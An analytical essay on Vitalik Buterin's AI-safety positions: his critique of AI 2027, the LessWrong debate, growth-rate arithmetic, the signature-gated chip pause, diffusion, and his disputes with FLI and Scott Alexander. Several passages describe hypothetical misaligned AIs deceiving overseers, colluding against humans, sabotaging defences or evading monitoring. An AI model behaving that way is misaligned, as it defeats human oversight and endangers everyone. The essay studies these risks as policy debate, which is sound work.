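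However, the scenario needs much less than superhuman persuasion. *AI 2027* deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything, and says the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials trust Agent-5 because its advice is excellent and nothing has gone wrong. An assistant that looks for manipulation would find little to flag in good advice. It would have to work out that the adviser is misaligned, which OpenBrain's own monitoring fails to establish. The assistant might also be far weaker than the AI it is checking. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* puts the scenario's leading companies a year or two ahead of open-source AI.

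### Why a hegemon could be less safe

Buterin concludes from these defences that people can influence how large the leading AI's advantage is. AI 2027 assumes that this AI can easily dispose of everyone else, so the only hope is to make it benevolent. If Buterin is right, deliberately building one aligned AI hegemon may make the world less safe, because it removes the countermeasures people would need if the hegemon turned out to be misaligned. He also expects politics to tie such an AI closely to the military, which would make it harder to align. Even if America slows down in time, he sees no clear way for humanity to stop depending on a single mind staying aligned.

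This goes further than his 2023 objection, because he now doubts that a hegemon would even reduce the risk of extinction.

Whether Buterin is right depends on how much extra risk competition brings and how often the others could stop a misaligned leader. He gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a single careful project has a 10% chance of building a misaligned superintelligence that nobody can stop, and a race between several projects raises the chance that the leader is misaligned to 30%. Competition is then safer only if the others would stop a misaligned leader more than two-thirds of the time. A supporter of the single project can therefore accept his point about countermeasures and still disagree with him.

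The reply ends with seven policy implications. Three are familiar from AI safety: slowing down superintelligence, working on alignment and making laboratories more transparent. To slow AI down, Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He says it must not exempt the military, because he considers military-adjacent actors the main source of risk.

The other four are about spreading power. Opposing open-source AI becomes riskier, as does believing that American laboratories must beat China, because both can help one actor get far ahead. Buterin does not conclude that making frontier AI open source justifies speeding it up. He supports publicly provided AI, partly so that infrastructure operators can use new capabilities quickly. In the spirit of d/acc, he also prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". He thinks universal surveillance is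 unworkable without a hegemon, and that a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

### The exchange on LessWrong

Kokotajlo reposted the reply a day later, with his own comments, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agrees that a single aligned hegemon should not be the only path forward, and that opposing open source becomes riskier. He thinks armouring the sheep might be the only item on Buterin's list he disagrees with. He argues that societies handle murder by hunting down murderers because they cannot give everyone body armour. Kokotajlo wants international coordination to govern AGI, which he says would be a hegemon only in about the sense that the UN Security Council is one.

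But he does not expect anyone to be left to build the defences. He imagines OpenBrain and DeepCent absorbing or squashing their competitors during 2028, so that almost all the new technology comes from misaligned AIs working together. The world can therefore cure cancer and still have no protection. In the race ending, humanity never learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody can build Buterin's loyal assistants either. Even if France secured its power grid against hacking, it would still have to beat an army of robots from the world's two largest economies.

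Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of up to five pages, showing what people could start building now, where events would diverge and how the takeover would fail. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the assistants before OpenBrain's AI starts undermining them. Buterin did not respond in the thread.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, also asks where the defences would come from. If AI develops all of them and the best AIs are allied, they can fail to build whatever would stop a takeover, or build it badly. More companies might not help, because they would all use similar methods and data. This also weakens Buterin's argument about flawless code, which assumes that the superintelligent copies are willing to write it. Demski adds that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any that humans can think of.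 That may be true, but it is hard to test, because showing that any particular plan would fail doesn't disprove it.

Lukas Finnveden thinks that if rival AIs exist but are all misaligned, they would probably be motivated and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Something similar happens in AI 2027. The Chinese AI is the only one that understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 against the humans.

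Tom Davidson defends much of Buterin's case. He argues that taking over the physical world would require years of building, so defenders who are six months behind may still be in time. This makes him more hopeful about a world where only one laboratory solves alignment, and gives him a reason not to merge all the laboratories. Sabotage would also be risky for the AI, because OpenBrain's staff could ask both the AI and human experts for the fifty most promising defences and get suspicious if the AI missed a great idea. Kokotajlo replies that OpenAI already does not pursue outsiders' good ideas for limiting its power, and that nobody treats this as proof of bad intent.

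Davidson also questions why misaligned AIs would side with one another. One could inform on the rest in return for a reward from humans, whose legal institutions make their promises more credible. Finnveden favours offering such deals, but thinks it less than 50% likely that humans would promise AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so could prevent a takeover. Davidson accepts that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals and that humans might not be.

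Yudkowsky commented without having read the reply. He asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He noted that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences. These points don't address Buterin's technical claims, but they are a good reason to doubt that people would deploy defensive technology in time. Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. He relies on AI to make deployment much faster, so the defenders need access to an AI that is trustworthy and nearly as good as the leader's.

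### How a lead grows

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said rivals might not stay close if AI grows faster than exponentially. Under exponential growth, the ratios of power between AIs stay the same, but under faster growth a small lead widens. The worst case is a sudden step, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, because whoever makes that discovery first can use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

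Suppose one AI starts with a power of 2 and another with 1. If both grow at the same constant percentage rate, the first stays twice as powerful as the second. Now suppose that power *x* grows according to d*x*/d*t* = 0.1*x*², so that a stronger AI has a higher percentage growth rate. An AI that starts at *x*₀ then has power 1/(1/*x*₀ − 0.1*t*) at time *t*.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
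| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |

The formula makes the leader infinitely powerful after five years, when the follower would only just have reached 2, where the leader began. The formula must therefore break down before then. Buterin accepts what this implies for his own proposals, writing in *My response to AI 2027* that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up even somewhat.

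He also says that his arguments become more compelling the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees that a later arrival would leave more room for defensive technology. But a later start to the race does not keep the competitors close together once it begins. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* presents a scenario and says its course depends more on how quickly AI takes off than on the year takeoff happens.

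Since 2025 the evidence has moved towards shorter timelines. Buterin cited a trend in which the length of task that AI can complete alone doubled about every seven months, which would reach the length of a human career in the mid-2030s. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update for the evaluator METR, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in half of their attempts. If that pace continued, AI would reach 80,000 hours, the length of a career, in the spring of 2030. The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts that month, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors to the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

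Faster progress also makes each month of lead matter more. In the LessWrong exchange, Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead was probably too big for defenders to overcome, and said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. When task length doubles every seven months, the leader's task length is 1.8 times that of a rival six months behind. When it doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month lead gives the same ratio, and a six-month lead gives a ratio of 3.2. Task length is only a rough guide to power, but by this measure a rival must now be about half as many months behind to be as close in ability as before.

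Faster-than-exponential growth would also produce a shrinking doubling time. A separate METR study found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR had no decisive evidence of this, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The study covers only Anthropic, and if its rivals have sped up just as much, Anthropic's lead may not have grown.

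The task-length trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It is less clear how well the tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths estimated from METR's trend with the lengths of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If Naam is right, defenders have more time than the trend suggests, but the AI they would use to build their defences is also less capable.

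## Restraining AI without a single controller: the chip pause, diffusion and the break with the Future of Life Institute

If superintelligence is only a few years away, people may not have time to build the defences Buterin wants. In *d/acc*, published on 5 January 2025 as a follow-up to his techno-optimism essay, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling argument against his programme. The safety researchers who made it expected AGI in about three years and superintelligence three years later, so they thought governments would also have to slow the dangerous work, even if that upset powerful people. Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence, and he now explained which rules he would support if the danger was high and superintelligence might be five years away.

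Buterin was wary of regulation partly because it goes out of date. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety testing of models that cost over $100 million to train. Unlike many, he did not fear that it threatened open-source AI, because it covered only the most powerful models. But the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek then trained an excellent model for $6 million, and developers began shifting their spending from training models to running them. He also thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster, and governments by default exempt their militaries and the companies that work closely with them from safety rules.

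### Liability

Buterin's first choice is liability, which lets people sue whoever caused them harm. It does not depend on guessing what future AI will look like. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. Users who may have to pay for damage will want tools that keep checking what they want, rather than agents that act on their own. Making users liable also gives companies less reason to close their models, check everyone's identity or block whole regions.

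The usual objection to making users liable is that many are anonymous or could not pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replies that an AI company's average customer is big enough to be sued, so the company would still have to sell products that don't expose its customers to lawsuits. He accepts that this does not fully answer the objection, and would also consider liability for developers and for the companies that offer their models as a service. His most unusual idea is to hold the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over while causing a catastrophe. This would give laboratories and data centres a financial reason to secure their machines.

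Liability works best for accidents whose damage a company can pay for. A company worth $100 billion loses no more from causing $10 trillion of damage than from causing $100 billion, because it is bankrupt either way. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Buterin acknowledges that liability also does not reach militaries and other actors above the law.

### The soft pause

If he became convinced that liability was too weak, Buterin would want a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. One way to do it is to register AI hardware and verify where it is. He also describes a cryptographic version:

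1. Manufacturers put a secure component in every industrial AI chip, but not in consumer devices.
2. The chip keeps running only if it receives new signatures every week from all three of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
3. The same signatures work for every chip, so nobody can authorise one machine without authorising all the others.

The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would make it hard for the three bodies to pass them secretly to a favoured user. Buterin expects people to resist extending the scheme to their laptops because going online every week would be annoying. He aims for 90–99% rather than 100% to avoid putting spy chips in consumer devices or imposing draconian measures on small countries.

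Buterin contrasts this with a plan from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted America to race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept limits on its hardware. Buterin thinks this plan could combine the flaws of a race with those of centralisation. If the world has to limit AI, he would rather limit everyone equally.

The signature rule prevents the worst kind of single-actor control. No signatory can keep the chips running alone, or switch off a rival's chips while keeping its own side's on. But any signatory can stop the whole industry by withholding its signature. A government that captured one of the signatories could threaten a halt to win an unrelated concession, and the threat would be more credible if its own economy used little AI. This veto is still much less dangerous than control of a superintelligence, because switched-off chips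 cannot help anyone conquer the world.

The rule also makes accidental halts likely. If each body independently failed to sign in 1% of weeks, because of a lost key, a cyberattack or a budget dispute, the chips would stop in 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of weeks. The chance of at least one halt in a year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 79%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that chance to about 1.5%, and no single body could extract concessions from the industry by threatening not to sign. But two bodies could then keep the chips running over the objections of the third, which might be the only one without military ties.

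Buterin thinks the all-or-nothing design would make it difficult to exempt militaries, whereas a pause that relied on legal orders could end up exempting them. This is true of chips that contain the component, but a government could still order chips without it. Buterin's safeguard against that is random inspection, which militaries usually object to. If a military secretly ran 2% of the world's computing power on chips without the component, and a halt cut the world's total by 95%, the military's share of the remaining computing power would rise from 2% to 40%. The pause could then create the kind of dominant actor that Buterin fears, just when he thinks a lead matters most.

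Buterin makes a similar point when he argues against slowing technology in general. He writes that outside a totalitarian world, whoever finds the most deniable ways to cheat will get ahead. A pause of a year or two would give cheats less time to gain an advantage than a permanent ban would, but they would still gain one.

Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps, because whatever a supercomputer can do will probably be possible on a laptop five years later. The delay is meant to give people time to build defences. But a pause would also shut down most of the AI that could help build them, and in July 2025 he relied on that help to answer the objection that his defences would take too long. The pause is therefore most useful to people who have already started building defences.

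### What governments did in 2026

The American government has shown it can stop a leading AI model without using special chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a legal publication, called the government's wider arrangements for new models a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

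This was nearly the opposite of the soft pause, because one government acted alone against one company and could have spared a competitor it preferred. It was also much smaller, taking two finished models out of use for 19 days without stopping laboratories in other countries from training new ones. Existing law made it easy to restrict AI selectively, but restricting all developers equally still requires new hardware and three institutions that rival states trust.

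In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. A general ban gives a government less room to favor one developer than an order against a single company. But a national ban does not bind foreign developers, so it would need something like the international halt MIRI wants. Somebody would also still have to decide which systems count as precursors.

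### Requiring the leaders to share

In *Balance of power*, an essay of 30 December 2025, Buterin turned from temporarily holding the leaders back with a pause to helping everyone else catch up. He argues that economies of scale are growing, so an actor with twice the resources can make more than twice the progress. Large organisations used to lose some of this advantage because they were clumsy and because departing staff and imitators spread their knowledge. As he had warned in 2023, automation lets a few people run a huge operation. Ideas still spread, but control spreads less, because a company can sell a product worldwide and keep the power to change or disable it.

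Buterin therefore wants governments to require diffusion, the spread of technology and of control over it from leaders to everyone else. The European Union's rule that phones must use a common charging port is a mild example, because it makes a closed ecosystem harder to maintain. A stronger measure would tax products according to how proprietary they are and exempt companies that share the technology.

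A study group that discussed the essay objected that some things are naturally centralised. Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* gives the example of nineteenth-century railways, which needed enormous capital and which tinkerers could never open up and modify. The largest AI data centres resemble railways in this way. But a government can make a railway carry other companies' trains without giving each of them its own railway. Similarly, only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many more can run it if the developer releases its weights, the numbers that store what it learned.

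The more serious objection is that diffusion also spreads the ability to do harm. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that users can often easily remove its safeguards. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the AI Security Institute that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. GPT-6 Astra has broken into the institute's hardest test network, and if that gap holds, an open model will be able to do the same in the first half of 2027.

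Buterin replies that d/acc is meant to make diffusion safe. In January 2025 he criticised people who want decentralised AI but neglect defence, because where attack is easy, either a catastrophe happens or somebody poses as a protector and stays in power permanently. He also argued that central authorities can be the source of a danger, citing Covid-19, which he says may have started with research that several governments funded, and which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge as airborne.

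The reply works only if the defences are in place before the technology spreads, or at least keep up with it. A government can order companies to share their technology within months, but filtering the air in most buildings takes years. If Nielsen is right that some recipes for ruin have no defence at all, spreading the ability to find them only makes the world more dangerous.

The institute's estimate also shows why it is hard to choose the right amount of diffusion. Defenders have those four to seven months to prepare before everyone gets a new means of attack, but a misaligned or power-hungry laboratory could use the same lead against everybody else. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead was probably already too long to overcome. Shortening the gap would reduce the danger of a takeover but increase the danger of an attack by a small group, so the right length depends on which disaster is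 more likely.

### The Future of Life Institute

Buterin's worry about the politics of AI safety led him to disagree publicly with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit he had helped to fund that works on threats to humanity's survival. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him a vast number of its tokens as a marketing stunt, and he gave some of them to FLI. In a post on X on 13 March 2026, quoted in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, he said he had expected FLI to get $10–25 million for the tokens before the market dried up. It got about $500 million.

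FLI had shown Buterin a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work for peace and for helping people find the truth. He says FLI has since moved towards large-scale political and cultural campaigning. He wanted to correct posts that linked him to its policies. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* (2026) reports him saying that his donation did not endorse all of them. He feared that political action with so much money behind it could cause a backlash and, even if nobody intended it, solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* also quotes this passage.

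Buterin's main example is biosafety, where he says FLI mostly wants to build safeguards into AI models and DNA-making equipment so that they refuse to produce anything dangerous. He considers this fragile because people can trick a model or retrain it. He fears that supporters who rely entirely on such safeguards will next want to ban open-source AI, and then to help one "good-guy AI company" dominate the world and hold everyone else back. He writes that this approach makes the rest of the world your enemy.

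The first step in this chain is plausible. If users can strip the safeguards from an open model, a government that depends on safeguards has a reason to ban open models. The second step is much weaker, because the same government could license several companies, or stop all of them. FLI had also recently backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for keeping humans in charge and warns about AI concentrating power. Buterin praised the declaration as a very good philosophical path forward, and FLI's support for it is hard to see as a move towards one dominant company.

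His complaint about campaigning is also a problem for his own proposals. Governments will not give three international bodies the power to switch off the world's AI chips without a large and probably expensive campaign to persuade them. The complaint is more convincing as an objection to what a campaign asks for, such as rules that are easy to evade or that favour one company, than as an objection to any well-funded campaign.

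### The accelerationist objection

Guillaume Verdon, who founded Extropic and promotes effective accelerationism online as "Beff Jezos", opposes restraining AI. He debated Buterin on a podcast that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) reposted on 9 April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* According to the episode notes, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, they argued about whether anyone can steer acceleration at all and whether to slow AI down.

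Open technology and fast progress do not by themselves stop one AI from pulling ahead, so an accelerationist who fears concentrated power needs a reason to expect other AIs to keep up. Buterin's reason is that governments can require diffusion and people can build defences, both of which mean steering technology.

### Plan C

Buterin returned to the idea of a "good-guy AI company" in November 2026, in a dispute with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and whom Buterin had admired since he was a teenager. Alexander had criticised a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Under SURA, people who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world would resign and warn the media and governments. Alexander wanted to keep open an alternative called Plan C.

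In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) describes Plan C in four steps. The companies that care most about alignment race to widen their lead over the others. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They use the pause to make one AI as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. Yudkowsky's pivotal act would end the same race, but the winner would destroy its rivals' chips instead of releasing a safe AI.

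Buterin's objection is moral, and he takes it from Alexander's essays of the 2010s. Alexander argued that good people should prefer "asymmetric" weapons such as logical debate, which work better for those who are right. Violence and rhetoric are symmetric because they work equally well for anyone. Racing to build the strongest AI is also symmetric, since a company with terrible values can do it just as well. Buterin asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and most companies can tell themselves they are the good ones. He has only "medium confidence" in his argument.

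EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's further, practical warning that if several laboratories adopt Plan C, each may see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all of them say they are protecting the public. The pressure to stay ahead would then encourage secrecy and make the leaders trust fewer people. Critch made much the same argument in 2022 about laboratories that plan a pivotal act.

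Alexander answered that Plan C was never the first choice. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most careful companies second. Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees with him in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* but says Alexander clearly still supports a global pause. Buterin's claim that Plan C is the exact opposite of Alexander's old ideals is therefore too strong. Alexander argues that when bargaining fails, the better side should not simply surrender. He would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

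Pace offers different analogies. Suppose drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second group arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, it should arrest the second group too. The two sets of analogies differ in whether anyone can stop both sides. Mexico has a government that could do so, while Ukraine has no higher authority that will disarm Russia. If no one can halt every AI company, Alexander's case for backing the most careful one is at least understandable, though a Ukrainian soldier, unlike an AI company, does not risk killing everyone on Earth. If states could halt all the companies, they would have no reason to let any of them race.

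Buterin's proposals are meant to create that ability without giving it to one government. His November essay adds a "transparent sandbox", which EconoTimes describes as physically splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no organisation can easily control the complete set. According to a second EconoTimes report, *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he combines cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight with open models and widely shared defences. The sandbox applies the logic of the three signatures to the model itself. One company or state would find it harder to steal the model or use it alone, but a misaligned model could still deceive all the parties holding its weights at once, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*.
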